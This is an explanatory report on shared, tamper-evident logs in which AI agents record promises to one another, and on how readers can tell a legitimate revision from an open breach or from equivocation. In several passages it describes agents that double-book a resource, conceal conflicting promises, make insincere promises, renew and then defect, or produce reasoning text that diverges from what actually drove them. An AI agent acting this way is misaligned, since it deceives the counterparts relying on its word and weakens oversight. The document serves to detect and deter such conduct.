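# Telling an Honest Change of Mind from Equivocation in AI Agents' Commitment Logs

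## Commitment logs, changed promises and equivocation

A commitment log is a shared record where AI agents enter the promises they make to one another. Agents can add entries, but nobody can alter or delete an old one without leaving a detectable trace. The log's main purpose is to expose cases where an agent has made two promises and cannot keep both. For example, an agent that has promised the same hour to two customers can hide the conflict as long as each customer sees only its own correspondence. If both promises are in the log, anyone who reads it can find the conflict.

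Private logs are poor evidence for telling an honest change of mind from equivocation. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Agent Attestation*, notes that when agents of two organisations deal with each other, each side usually keeps its own log, which it can alter and which the other side never agreed to. A dispute then starts with two self-interested accounts that may conflict.

Agents often have good reasons to change or end a promise recorded in a shared log. For example, a customer may cancel, or both sides may agree on another day. If readers of the log treat every changed promise as a lie, they punish the agents that record their changes openly, and those agents will soon stop recording them.

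An agent, S, rents out a single machine. On Monday S promises it to agent A for Friday, 09:00 to 17:00. On Wednesday S promises it to agent B for the same hours. S signs both promises, and both go into the log. A reader who finds these two entries on Thursday can't tell from them what happened. A may have cancelled on Tuesday, S may have held the machine for A only until noon on Tuesday and A let the time pass, or S may have accepted more money from B without telling A. To tell these histories apart, the reader needs the terms of each promise, any entry that later changed or ended it, and a reliable order among the entries.

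### What a commitment consists of

Research on multi-agent systems has had a compact way of writing promises down since the 1990s. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, use a notation that goes back to Singh's work of 1999. They write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u): the debtor x commits to the creditor y that if the condition r comes to hold, x will bring about u. Where nothing has to happen first, they put ⊤, the logician's sign for "true", in the place of the condition. S's two promises then look like this:

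- C(S, A, ⊤, A has the machine on Friday from 09:00 to 17:00)
- C(S, B, ⊤, B has the machine on Friday from 09:00 to 17:00)

Their worked example is an appointment with a doctor. The doctor, Alessia, has a standing commitment to send the patient, Bianca, a list of free slots if Bianca asks for one. When Bianca asks, the commitment becomes unconditional. Alessia sends two slots, 14:00 and 16:00, which discharges that commitment and creates a new one. If Bianca commits to one of the slots, Alessia will commit to it as well. Bianca picks 14:00, Alessia confirms, and each is now committed to the other to attend at that time.

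On this account, an offer is already a commitment, conditional on the other side's acceptance. S might offer Friday to A if A pays a deposit, and on the same day offer it to B if B pays one. Whether the two offers conflict depends on whether both conditions can come true, so a reader of the log needs each entry to include the condition.

Chopra and Singh list five elementary operations on commitments: create, release, cancel, delegate and assign. The creditor can release the debtor from a commitment. The debtor can also cancel it, which this report calls revocation. Delegation replaces the debtor, and assignment replaces the creditor. They also insist that commitments progress through what the parties communicate, and that private reasoning does not change them. If S decides on Tuesday to drop A and tells nobody, its commitment to A still stands. The change of mind counts only once S expresses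 it in a form the others can see, and a log records where that falls in the sequence of events.

### How an append-only log works

The technology behind such logs comes from web security. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), a paper that proposes the same kind of log for the actions of AI agents.

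The log relies on hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces an entirely different string. The log operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, so anyone who alters an old entry changes the root.

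From time to time the operator publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's root and number of entries. A can then check that S's promise is in the log without downloading the rest of it. The operator sends A an inclusion proof, the few neighbouring hashes A needs to compute the root from the entry. A hashes the entry, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and compares the final hash with the root in the checkpoint. For a log of eight entries the proof holds three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. *Right to History* cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

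A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that the log at an earlier checkpoint is the unchanged beginning of the log at a later one. If Monday's checkpoint covers S's promise to A and the operator deletes it from the log on Wednesday, the operator cannot produce a valid consistency proof from Monday's checkpoint to Thursday's.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, one with the promise to A and one with the promise to B, and show each customer only the log that suits it. Each log passes every test above by itself. This is called a split view, and it can be detected only by comparing what A and B received. Two signed checkpoints with different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator equivocated, since an honest log has one root at any given length. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft for logs about AI agents, assigns this comparison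 to monitors, which collect checkpoints and look for such pairs. The draft also provides for witnesses, third parties that countersign a checkpoint to attest that they have seen the log in a consistent state. If A and B both insist on the countersignature of the same honest witness, the operator cannot serve them different logs. Hood concedes that witnesses that collude with the operator can countersign both versions.

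### A fault of the log and a fault of the agent

Engineers who build these logs call the split view "equivocation", a word that becomes confusing when the entries are promises. The current standard is *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It covers signed statements about products, chiefly software, which their issuers register with a "transparency service", the operator of the log. It defines equivocation as a state in which the service gives different readers inconsistent proofs, with conflicting claims about which statement stands at a given position. Non-equivocation is a state in which all the proofs come from one data structure that describes a single sequence of statements.

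Both definitions describe the service and put no limit on what an issuer may write. Birkholz and colleagues expect issuers to change their statements. An issuer may amend what it has said about a product as its view changes, and a later statement may supersede an earlier one by the same issuer on the same subject. An issuer that learns of a change in a product's quality should register a new statement. Different issuers may contradict each other. Registration proves who made a statement but not that it is true. Issuers may even encrypt their statements so that the service cannot read them.

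So a log can fully satisfy the standard and still hold both of S's promises. Every reader sees the same two entries in the same order and every proof checks out, but S has promised one machine to two customers. In this reference, "equivocation" therefore refers to the agent's fault of having two commitments in force at the same time when it cannot keep both. "Split view" remains the name for the operator's fault. RFC 9943 itself uses "equivocate" more loosely once, in its threat model, for malicious actors who give different signed statements to different parties.

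The two faults also need different checks. A reader can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, without understanding the entries. To find an equivocating agent, somebody has to read the entries and work out that Friday from 09:00 to 17:00 is the same period in both and that there is only one machine. Readers still have to compare checkpoints first, because they can't compare an entry with one the operator has hidden from them.

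Numbering the entries in a log is not enough to tell a changed promise from equivocation. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a related problem in checking the work of chains of AI components. Its "commitments" are hashes of computed results rather than promises, but two of them can still conflict even when their sequence numbers increase properly, because a number is not tied to a particular piece of work. The paper's remedy is a registry that accepts at most one commitment from each recorder for each task identifier. The paper states that this is a weaker guarantee than one claim per task.

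A commitment log could likewise refuse any second promise of the machine for Friday, but S could get round this rule by listing the machine under another name. The rule would also stop an honest S from renting the machine to B after A has cancelled, unless the log could recognise a cancellation. RFC 9943's rule on supersession does not transfer to promises as it stands either. A software vendor may correct its own list of components whenever it likes, but if a new entry by S on the same subject were enough to replace the old one, S could erase its obligation to A simply by promising the machine to B.

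Issuers can escape scrutiny more simply by staying off the log. Birkholz and colleagues note that an issuer can refuse to register some or all of its statements, and they advise readers to accept no statement without a receipt from a service they trust. B should therefore give little weight to an unlogged promise from S, and should check S's other entries before relying on a logged one. The standard lets an issuer group its statements under a subject, which here could be the machine, but the issuer chooses the label, so B should search every entry S has signed.

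### Four findings

What should the reader on Thursday conclude? It depends on what the log holds besides the two promises.

Suppose A released S on Tuesday, and the log records the release before the promise to B. Or suppose the promise to A included a term that it would lapse at noon on Tuesday unless A had paid, and A had not. In either case, S was free to rent the machine to B on Wednesday. The finding is legitimate revision, because the commitment's terms or its creditor allowed the change and the log showed this before S made any promise that depended on it.

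Now suppose that neither A nor the terms allowed S to withdraw, but S logged a notice on Tuesday that it would not supply A, then promised the machine to B on Wednesday. This is an open breach. S has broken its word, and A may well have a claim against it, but A learned on Tuesday that it had to look elsewhere, and no other promise in force contradicted the one B received.

The finding is equivocation if the order of the entries is not in doubt and the log contains nothing that ended the promise to A before S made the promise to B. S is at fault from Wednesday, when it first has two commitments in force and cannot keep both, although nobody goes without a machine until Friday. If A released S on Thursday, the conflict would end, but it would still have existed for a day. The finding is the same whether S meant to cheat one of its customers or two copies of the same software each took a booking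 without checking with the other.

A careless double booking goes under the same heading as a fraud, and a deliberate but open breach gets its own, because the headings reflect whether others can rely on the log. After an open breach, the log still shows accurately what S owes and to whom. After an equivocation, A and B each hold a promise that looks sound, and at least one of them will make plans around a promise that S will not keep. Separate headings also give an agent that must let somebody down a reason to announce it first, since the agent would gain nothing by doing so if readers judged announcement and silence alike.

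Sometimes a reader cannot choose between these findings because the log contains a revocation or release but doesn't show whether it came before the promise to B. Issuers sign statements before submitting them, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order in the log may not match the order of signing unless the service's published policy guarantees that it does. For example, a release that A signed on Tuesday may enter the log on Thursday. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* describes a harder case, in which a recorder loses its connection for an unknown length of time and registers its entries once it reconnects. While disconnected, it could commit to two different results without anyone seeing either, a gap that the paper calls an "equivocation window". The order can also be uncertain when the promises are in two separate logs. When the order is unknown,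 the reader should find that it cannot be established, because presuming guilt would punish agents for slow connections and presuming innocence would give any equivocating agent an excuse.

### Why insincerity is a separate question

A promise is insincere if the debtor did not intend to keep it when making it. Sincerity is a separate question from all four findings. S could promise the machine only to A, with no intention of handing it over. The log would then show one ordinary entry, and comparing entries would reveal no fault. Conversely, the careless double booking is an equivocation in which S intended to keep each promise when making it.

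*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a draft format for signed transcripts of what agents do. The transcripts can include the reasoning text that a language model produces before it acts, and one goal of the format is to detect inconsistencies between reasoning and action. The draft also warns that this text might diverge from the reasoning that actually produced the action. A transcript in which S plans to cheat A would be strong evidence of bad faith, but a transcript without such a plan would be only weak evidence of good faith, since S may have had a plan that the transcript didn't record.

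### What agent logs record at present

This machinery is useful for promises only if agents have a format for logging them. Most current proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and which expire after six months at most and carry no endorsement. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists at least seven others that define some signed or chained record of what an agent did. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the architecture of RFC 9943 to signed records of an agent's material actions. An action is over when it is recorded, but a promise concerns something that has yet to happen, so its record has to allow for what may happen to the promise in the meantime.

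The draft on conversation records illustrates the gap. Its six types of entry are user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. S's promise to A would appear only as a sentence in a message, with no field for the creditor, the condition or the hours. A reader, or a program searching for conflicts, would have to interpret ordinary language to identify those details. The entry types follow from the draft's purpose. It reviews logging requirements in about a dozen regulations and standards, including the EU AI Act, and identifies eleven common ones. These include timestamps, retention periods and protection against tampering, but none concerns what one agent owes another.

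Hood's log draft for the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for traffic between agents, specifies a log of changes to the status of an agent's identity. The draft, which expires on 27 November 2026, requires a log to accept five types of event: the issue of an agent's founding identity document, the revocation of that document, and the suspension, reinstatement and deprecation of the agent. "Revocation" here means ending an identity, not withdrawing a promise. The draft expressly excludes declarations of what an agent is about to do, treating them as a separate problem with separate threats.

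Who signs the entries matters as much as which events the log records. In this design, the platform that governs the agents signs every entry, and nobody else may submit one. This works well for identity events, because an agent cannot forge or omit parts of its own history. But a promise needs the debtor's own signature. If only the platform has signed the entry, A has only the platform's word for what S promised. The design also requires a great deal of trust in the platform. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could refuse valid entries, backdate them or run two parallel logs, and the witness rules that would limit the damage are left to a later version.

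A companion draft of June 2026, *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026), comes much closer to a promise. It specifies a Transaction Record for deals between agents. The seller drafts and signs the record, the buyer checks it against the original request and the advertised price and countersigns, and the finished record goes into the AGTP log before the seller starts work. It names both parties (a debtor and a creditor, in the terms used here), the price, the means of settlement, when the parties committed themselves and when the dispute period ends.

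The record would still fall short for S and its machine. It gives a method such as BOOK, the scope of the service and the number of the original request, but not the details of the work. Friday's hours would be in that request, so a reader who compared the records for A and B would see two bookings but could not tell from the log whether they overlap. The draft's cancellation rule applies between the seller's signature and the buyer's, when either side may withdraw and must log the reason. Once both have signed, the record has no field that would let a later entry end or replace the promise. The record also has no settled place in the log, since none of the five event types in the May draft covers transactions, and a log may admit a new type only after someone has defined and registered it.

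*ATXN* (2026), another draft, proposes a standard bundle of records for agents' transactions as a basis for escrow, dispute resolution and the allocation of liability. The design relies on existing contract law and does not treat agents as legal persons.

The simplest promise format comes from an experiment in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), where some test runs instruct a language model to keep a ledger of its promises. Each entry records the promise, the creditor it is owed to and a status, which the agent updates when somebody releases the promise, or when the agent fulfills it or puts it on hold to check something. The draft standards have no status field. But the agent that made the promises also writes and updates the ledger, and the system shows it back to the same agent, so A and B could not use it to check S's word.

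## Writing a log entry with a known end: terms and expiry

A shared log, unlike that ledger, must contain nothing the debtor can overwrite. When S makes a promise, it writes into the entry when and how the promise can end. Every later event gets its own entry, and readers work out from all the entries whether the promise still stands.

### The fields an entry needs

Each promise needs a unique identifier that never changes. Otherwise a release that reads "A no longer needs the machine" could apply to any of A's bookings. The identifier must also fix the promise's content. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017), a paper on generating message protocols from commitments, uses keys for this purpose. Once a merchant has quoted for order number 1, it cannot send another quote under that number with a different item or price. If a log accepted two different promises under one identifier, S could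 wait until A released one and then claim that A had released the other.

Promises can change by agreement, so the entry also needs a version number. Suppose A signs a release of a morning booking while a revised version for the whole day is on its way into the log. If the release gives only the booking's identifier, nobody can tell which version A meant to release. Adding a hash of the exact text identifies the version. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol from Google for purchases by AI agents, does this for receipts. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, each receipt contains a hash of the "mandate", or signed authorisation, that it accepts or rejects. AP2's own version numbers identify the format, so the 1 in "mandate.payment.1" stays the same however often a user changes the budget. A commitment entry needs one version number for the format and another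 for the promise.

A log entry should give the debtor and creditor stable names, because without the creditor's name a reader cannot tell whether a release came from the agent with the right to give it. The entry should also separate the condition from the promised action and give each its own times. "S will help A on Friday" is useless for finding conflicts because almost any other promise is compatible with it.

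The resource has a separate field because two different actions can use up the same thing. If S promises A a simulation and B a backup, a reader can tell that both need the same machine only if the entries name it. Quantity matters too, because two bookings for Friday need not conflict if S owns ten machines. If any of several machines will do, the entry can list them and the number A needs. AP2 describes acceptable purchases this way, for example one pair of shoes in either of two styles.

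The period when a promise is in force differs from the time set for the promised action. S is bound by its promise to A from Monday, although A gets the machine only on Friday. AP2 gives a mandate an expiry time and separately limits the dates when a payment may go through. An entry with no set end stays in force until somebody ends it, even if S's owner switched S off long ago.

The entry must also state who may end the promise and with what notice, or readers cannot tell a legitimate revision from an open breach. An entry that revises an earlier one must name it. If S and A move the start from 08:00 to 09:00 and the new entry doesn't refer to the old one, the log contains two promises of the same machine for the same day, and a program searching for conflicts would report an equivocation.

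Here is S's promise to A as a complete entry, which the log records at 09:00 on Monday 12 October 2026:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | S-0417 |
| Version | 1, in format commitment.1 |
| Debtor | S |
| Creditor | A |
| Condition | A's payment of a €200 deposit is in the log before 12:00 on Tuesday 13 October |
| Promised action | A has sole use of the machine from 09:00 to 17:00 on Friday 16 October |
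| Resource | Machine M1, its whole capacity, for those hours |
| In force from | The log time of this entry |
| In force until | 12:00 on Tuesday if A has not met the condition; otherwise 17:00 on Friday |
| Who may end it | A, at any time before 09:00 on Friday, without notice; S, only before A has paid, with two hours' notice |
| Replaces | Nothing |
| Clock | Log time, in UTC; each period includes its first instant and excludes its last |
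| Signature | S, with key K3, valid until 31 December 2026 |

The clock field prevents two disputes. A deposit logged at exactly 12:00 is late, and a booking that ends at 17:00 doesn't overlap with one that starts at 17:00. King and colleagues use the same convention when they turn "within ten time points" into a database query that selects events from zero up to, but not including, ten.

A reader will eventually meet an ending term that its software doesn't recognise. AP2 requires anyone checking a mandate to treat an unknown constraint as unmet. Under the equivalent rule for promises, the reader would treat S as still bound, because A could lose the machine if the reader wrongly concluded that S was free.

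### Why the entry never changes

The table does not record whether the promise is still in force, because a reader on Thursday wants to know what S owed on Wednesday, when it promised the machine to B. If S had updated a status field since then, the field would show only whether the promise is in force on Thursday. If S had changed the entry's terms, the reader would be judging what S did on Wednesday by terms that did not exist then.

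Cupid, a language for specifying commitments that Chopra and Singh published in 2015, avoids this by treating status as the result of a query. King and colleagues explain that an agent keeps a database of the messages it has sent and received, and Cupid computes the state of each commitment from them. The same query can run over a log's entries up to any chosen moment. If the log's only entries about S-0417 are S's promise at 09:00 on Monday and A's deposit at 10:30 on Tuesday, the query for Wednesday returns an unconditional commitment to A. If A logs a release on Thursday, the result changes for Thursday but not for Wednesday.

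The alternative is to appoint somebody to keep the statuses up to date. Costantini (2014), in *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems*, describes an earlier design in which an "institutional" agent sees every message, creates the resulting commitments and maintains the list. Readers then have to trust that agent's judgement about each commitment, whereas with append-only entries they can repeat the calculation themselves.

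### The life of a commitment

Costantini adds a sixth operation, discharge, to the five described earlier (create, release, cancel, delegate and assign). A debtor discharges a commitment by keeping it, as S does by giving A the machine on Friday. If S delegates the job to another provider, T, the machine becomes free for B only if the entry states that S no longer has to supply it when T fails.

A further event, detachment, happens when the condition comes true. A's deposit detaches S's commitment, which from then on is unconditional.

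Cupid attaches deadlines to these events. In King and colleagues' example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to a customer. If the customer pays within ten time points of the quote, the commitment detaches, and the merchant has five time points from the payment to ship the goods. Shipping in time discharges the commitment. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the commitment has "expired", and if the customer pays but the merchant doesn't ship in time, it is "violated".

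With hours as the unit, counted from 09:00 on Monday, S's promise looks like this in Cupid's notation:

```
commitment Hire S to A
create promise
detach deposit[, promise + 27]
discharge access[, promise + 96]
```

The twenty-seven hours end at noon on Tuesday, and the ninety-six at 09:00 on Friday, by which time S must have given A access. If A hasn't paid by Tuesday noon, the promise lapses and nobody is at fault, but if A has paid and S hasn't opened access by Friday morning, S has broken its promise. An entry with a single "valid until" field would be ambiguous, because the date could be A's deadline for paying or S's deadline for delivering. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, likewise give a buyer's commitment two deadlines, with the buyer promising to pay by one date if the seller delivers by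 another.

By default, Cupid also treats a period with no stated limits as running from zero to infinity. If S left out the deadline for access, its commitment could never count as violated, however long A waited. A missing deadline favours whichever party has to act next, so that party has a reason to leave it out.

The language also supports exceptions and nesting, which both suit a commitment log. With an exception, a shipment can count as performance unless somebody reports damage within five time points. S's entry needs such an exception, because access at 09:00 is of little use if S takes the machine back at 11:00. The promise could count as kept unless A logs an interruption before 17:00. Nesting lets an event in one commitment trigger another commitment. For example, S could make a second commitment to refund the deposit if it violates the first.

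*Tosca*'s grammar has events for creation, detachment, discharge, expiry and violation, but none for cancellation or release. A designer could imitate a release with an exception, so that S owes access unless A has logged a release. Separate entry types for cancellation and release would be clearer, since a reader of the log needs to see who ended the promise.

*Tosca* addresses cases where the two parties have seen different messages. In one example, the customer pays an escrow service instead of the merchant. The customer then believes that the merchant owes a delivery, but the merchant doesn't know about the payment. King and colleagues call this misalignment. Their method adds messages that forward the missing information, so that a debtor can always learn what strengthens the creditor's claim and a creditor can learn what weakens it. They admit that the method makes alignment possible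 but doesn't force any agent to send the messages.

A shared log removes much of this problem, but only if the events are logged. If A pays S's bank at 11:00 on Tuesday and nobody logs the payment, A believes it has a machine and S believes the promise has lapsed. S may then rent the machine to B in good faith. S's entry therefore makes the promise conditional on a logged payment, which gives A a reason to make sure the payment is logged.

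Expiry here results from something not happening, so the log has no entry for it. Inclusion proofs can show A that its deposit is in the log, but they cannot show B that no deposit is there. To establish that S's promise to A lapsed, B needs a checkpoint that covers everything the log recorded before noon on Tuesday, and it has to search all the entries up to that point. S could save B some work by logging a notice that the promise had lapsed, but B should still check the notice, because S would benefit if it were false.

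### How long a promise should last

Suppose A needs a machine without interruption for thirty days, and S promises it for one short term at a time. If A's need lasts D and each term lasts L, S has to log about D/L entries, counting the first promise and its renewals.

In return, A finds out sooner if S changes its mind. If S decides partway through a term to stop supplying A and tells nobody, the log still shows the promise until the term runs out, so A is exposed for at most L. If S is equally likely to change its mind at any moment in the term, the average exposure is L/2.

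These figures assume that S renews at the last possible moment, which leaves no time to try again if something goes wrong. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that issues certificates to websites, advises its users to renew at about two thirds of a certificate's lifetime, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). If S follows that advice and each new term runs from the moment of renewal, S needs half as many entries again. A's average exposure rises to 2L/3, because S never lets the last third of a term run down. For a need of thirty days the results are:

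| Term | When S renews | Entries | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Time to retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | At the end | 720 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |
| 1 hour | At two thirds | 1,080 | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 day | At the end | 30 | 1 day | 12 hours | None |
| 1 day | At two thirds | 45 | 1 day | 16 hours | 8 hours |

More generally, if S renews after a fraction f of each term, it logs about D/(fL) entries, A's average exposure is L(1 − f/2), and S has (1 − f)L in which to retry. These figures change if an early renewal adds a full term to the end of the current one. If S renews two thirds of the way through a term, A's exposure could then reach 4L/3. Each renewal should therefore include its own start and end.

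The assumption that changes of mind are spread evenly over a term is a simplification. An agent that reconsiders each promise when it comes up for renewal will mostly change its mind at the end of a term, so A's exposure will be close to zero. A dishonest S could renew first and look for a better offer right after, which brings the exposure close to L. The upper limit holds in both cases, but only if S stops renewing once it has changed its mind. A script that renews every hour regardless of S's plans would leave A unaware of the change for the full thirty days.

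If a debtor logs its revocation immediately, the exposure lasts only until A reads the log, whatever the value of L. So expiry mainly protects against debtors that stop writing to the log, whether they have crashed, lost their keys or are hiding something.

A short term also makes it easier for an agent to stay honest. If B offers S a better price at 10:20 and S's term with A ends at 11:00, S can wait forty minutes and accept with a clear record. If the term had twenty-nine days left, S would have a much stronger motive to promise the machine to B while still committed to A.

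Short terms make a promise weaker, as the Friday booking shows. If S's promise lapsed at 09:00 every morning unless S renewed it, A would learn of a silent change of mind within a day. But S could also drop A without fault on any morning, including Friday's, when A would have no time to find another machine. Short terms suit a need that continues from day to day, where each term brings A some of what it wants, but they work badly for a single future action.

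### Expiry in deployed systems

The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates securely, uses expiry dates to limit how long an attacker can hide new releases. The attacker cannot forge the signed list of current software but can keep serving an old, genuine list, so that computers never learn of a security fix. Every signed file therefore has an expiry date, after which the updater rejects it. The file that lists the most trusted keys typically lasts for months or a year, because people have to sign it with keys they store offline. A small file that points to the latest release commonly needs a new signature every day, which a server can add automatically.

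The same division would solve the problem with the Friday booking. S could sign one promise that binds it until Friday at 17:00, then log a short hourly confirmation that the booking still stands. If a confirmation were missing, A would know within the hour that something might be wrong, but S would still owe A the machine. This takes as many log entries as hourly renewals. S could no longer end the commitment by staying silent, so it may want a higher price.

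Web certificates show how L shrinks when renewal takes little effort. Until March 2026, a certificate could last at most 398 days. SD Times' *Preparing for TLS certificate lifetimes dropping from 398 days to 47 days* reports that the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted in April 2025 to lower this limit in steps. It fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt is moving faster than the limit requires. Its default will drop from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 in 2028, and it already offers six-day certificates.

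A website that always takes the longest-lasting certificate permitted will need about eight a year instead of about one. In exchange, a thief who steals its key unnoticed at a random moment can use it for about 24 days on average instead of 199.

The Forum's reasons carry over to promises fairly well. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* lists six, including that the facts behind a certificate go out of date and that expiry protects where revocation fails. Revocation often fails on the web. Dean Coclin of DigiCert, a certificate issuer, told SD Times that lists of revoked certificates can grow large enough to slow browsing, and that asking the issuer about each certificate reveals which sites a person visits. A hurried agent that reads S's promise and skips the later entries is much like a browser that doesn't check for revocation. The expiry time protects that agent because it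 is part of the promise.

Shorter certificates also come with more recent checks. Let's Encrypt now lets a site that has proved control of its domain rely on that proof for 30 days. The period will drop to 10 days, and in 2028 to seven hours, so nearly every renewal will involve a new check. Renewing a promise should also require a check, because otherwise a script could keep renewing it regardless of whether it still holds. Before each renewal, S's software should confirm that the machine works and that S still means to supply it to A.

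A site that forgets to renew its certificate suffers when it lapses, so its owner has good reason to be careful, whereas a lapsed promise frees the debtor and harms the creditor. The web's experience with short certificate lifetimes is therefore better evidence about honest mistakes than about debtors who pretend to forget because they have had a better offer.

AP2 is the closest of these systems to agent commerce, but its mandates are authorisations, not promises. A user permits an agent to buy something within set limits, and an agent that finds nothing suitable hasn't broken a promise. The closest thing to a promise is the merchant's signature on the order, which signals that the merchant will fulfil it. AP2 leaves the contents of that order to other protocols.

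Google released version 0.2 of AP2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The announcement came on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Version 0.2 covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits on the purchase, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular order. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent's task allows.

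How soon that is depends on the task. The open mandates in the documentation's examples last exactly one hour. But the documentation also describes an agent that waits for a pair of shoes to fall below $100, which could take weeks, and a mandate for twelve monthly payments has to last at least eleven months. Renewal is inconvenient here because the user has to come back and authenticate, and the mandate was meant to let the user leave. So L stays close to D, and AP2 instead limits the damage with caps on the amount and lists of permitted sellers.

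AP2 makes the expiry time optional in closed mandates for both the order and the payment. To prevent duplicate purchases, it also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the last one. If a merchant never replies and the closed mandate has no expiry, the agent could have no safe time to try another merchant. Commitment entries should be required to state when the commitment ends, partly to cover cases where the other party never replies.

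### How expiry fails

The most common failure is a missed renewal. TechTarget cites a 2025 survey by CyberArk, a security vendor, in which 72 percent of organisations had at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year. CyberArk has a commercial interest in a high figure, but the survey predates the shorter certificate lifetimes. Help Net Security describes one cause that agents could easily reproduce. Some sites renew at a fixed interval written into a script, and Let's Encrypt advises them to search for values such as 80 or 60 days. A script that renews every 80 days would leave a site with an expired certificate for 16 days in every cycle once lifetimes drop to 64 days.

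Let's Encrypt's remedy is a protocol that lets the issuer tell each site when to renew. In a commitment log, the reminder should come from the creditor because it has the most to lose. A's agent could ask S for a renewal two thirds of the way through the term, and start looking for another machine if S hasn't responded by, say, five sixths.

A renewal logged after a term ends should count as a new promise that starts at its own log time, so it cannot cover the gap. Suppose S's term with A ended at 11:00, S promised the machine to B at 11:10, and S logged a "renewal" for A at 11:20. The first two entries are consistent, and the third creates the equivocation. If the renewal were backdated to 11:00, the promise to B would look like the equivocation instead.

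Clock differences and delays can make it unclear whether an action fell within a term. A may have sent its deposit at 11:59 by its own clock, while the log recorded it at 12:01. S's entry settles this by making log time decisive, though A then bears the risk of a slow log. King and colleagues note a rule of thumb from Cranefield (2005) that every interval should be about ten times as long as the largest clock difference and message delay. If entries can take five minutes to reach the log, terms shorter than about fifty minutes will produce regular disputes about what arrived in time. Reducing L therefore stops helping well before L reaches zero.

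A subtler problem arises when a creditor comes to rely on renewal. If S has renewed every day for four weeks, A may stop looking for alternatives and accept work that depends on the machine. When S lets the next term lapse, the log shows an ordinary expiry and no fault. S had promised A nothing beyond the current day, but few business partners would consider its silence fair. The parties can address this in advance with a second commitment, for example that S will log either a renewal or a notice of non-renewal at least six hours before each term ends. S can still stop renewing, but if it does so without that notice, the log will show that it broke the second commitment.

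A promise can also outlast the key that signed it. Suppose S signs a promise on Monday with a key that expires on Wednesday. A reader who verifies the signature on Friday should check whether the key was valid at the entry's log time. If the key had to be valid on Friday, S could escape any promise by letting its key expire.

S also needs a working key to renew the promise, revoke it or agree to a change, and this is harder to provide for than the reader's check. If the entry identifies S only by the old key, nobody can connect S's later entries with the promise. The debtor field should therefore hold an identity that survives a change of key, and each new key needs a signed record linking it to that identity. None of the five event types in Hood's identity log is a change of key, so a commitment log built on that draft would have to add one.

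AP2 ties an open mandate to the agent's key, so the mandate becomes useless if the agent loses the key. This works for a permission, because the user can sign another. But if a promise expired with the debtor's key, the creditor would lose it through no fault of its own. A log's rules could forbid promises that run beyond the life of the signing key, but if keys lasted only 45 days, as Let's Encrypt's certificates do, a one-year promise would take at least nine entries.

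## Revocation and release: who may end a promise, and when it takes effect

Expiry ends a promise at a time both sides knew from the start, but plans often change sooner. A may find on Tuesday that it no longer needs the machine, or S may learn that the machine needs repair on Friday. Someone then has to log a new entry, and readers need to know whose entry can end the promise and when it takes effect.

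### Whose signature ends a promise

A release is the simplest case. S owes the machine to A alone, so A can give up its claim, and the log needs only A's signature.

S can revoke the promise under a right that it reserved in the original entry. S-0417 lets S withdraw before A has paid, with two hours' notice. The revocation needs S's signature and should cite the term that allows it, so that a reader can check whether A had paid and whether S gave the notice. (A debtor that uses such a right again and again raises a separate doubt, about whether it ever meant its promises.)

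S can also revoke without having the right to, for example on Wednesday, after A has paid. The log should still accept the entry, because otherwise A would go on expecting a machine that won't come. The entry ends the commitment but leaves A's claim to compensation intact.

| Entry | Signature needed | What the entry must contain | Finding if S then promises the machine to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A | Identifier, version and hash of the promise | Legitimate revision |
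| Release by A's delegate | The delegate | The same, plus a reference to the entry in which A appointed the delegate | Legitimate revision |
| Revocation under a reserved right | S | The same as a release, plus the term S relies on | Legitimate revision, once any notice period has ended |
| Revocation without a right | S | The same as a release, plus a statement that S claims no right | Open breach |

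An entry in which S writes "A has released me" does not end the promise, because it is only S's account of what A did. A reader who finds such an entry should look for A's own record of the release.

A release should also be final. If A releases S at 10:00 and regrets it at 11:00, S may have promised the machine to B in between. A therefore can't revive the old promise alone, and S would have to sign a new one with a new identifier.

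### Agents that obey the wrong person

Signatures would matter less if agents could reliably tell from a conversation who may release them from a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (October 2026), Wei and colleagues tested whether they can. In their scripted episodes, a team shares one AI assistant in a company chat. One member, Alice, asks it to do something once a condition holds, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. A later message cancels the request.

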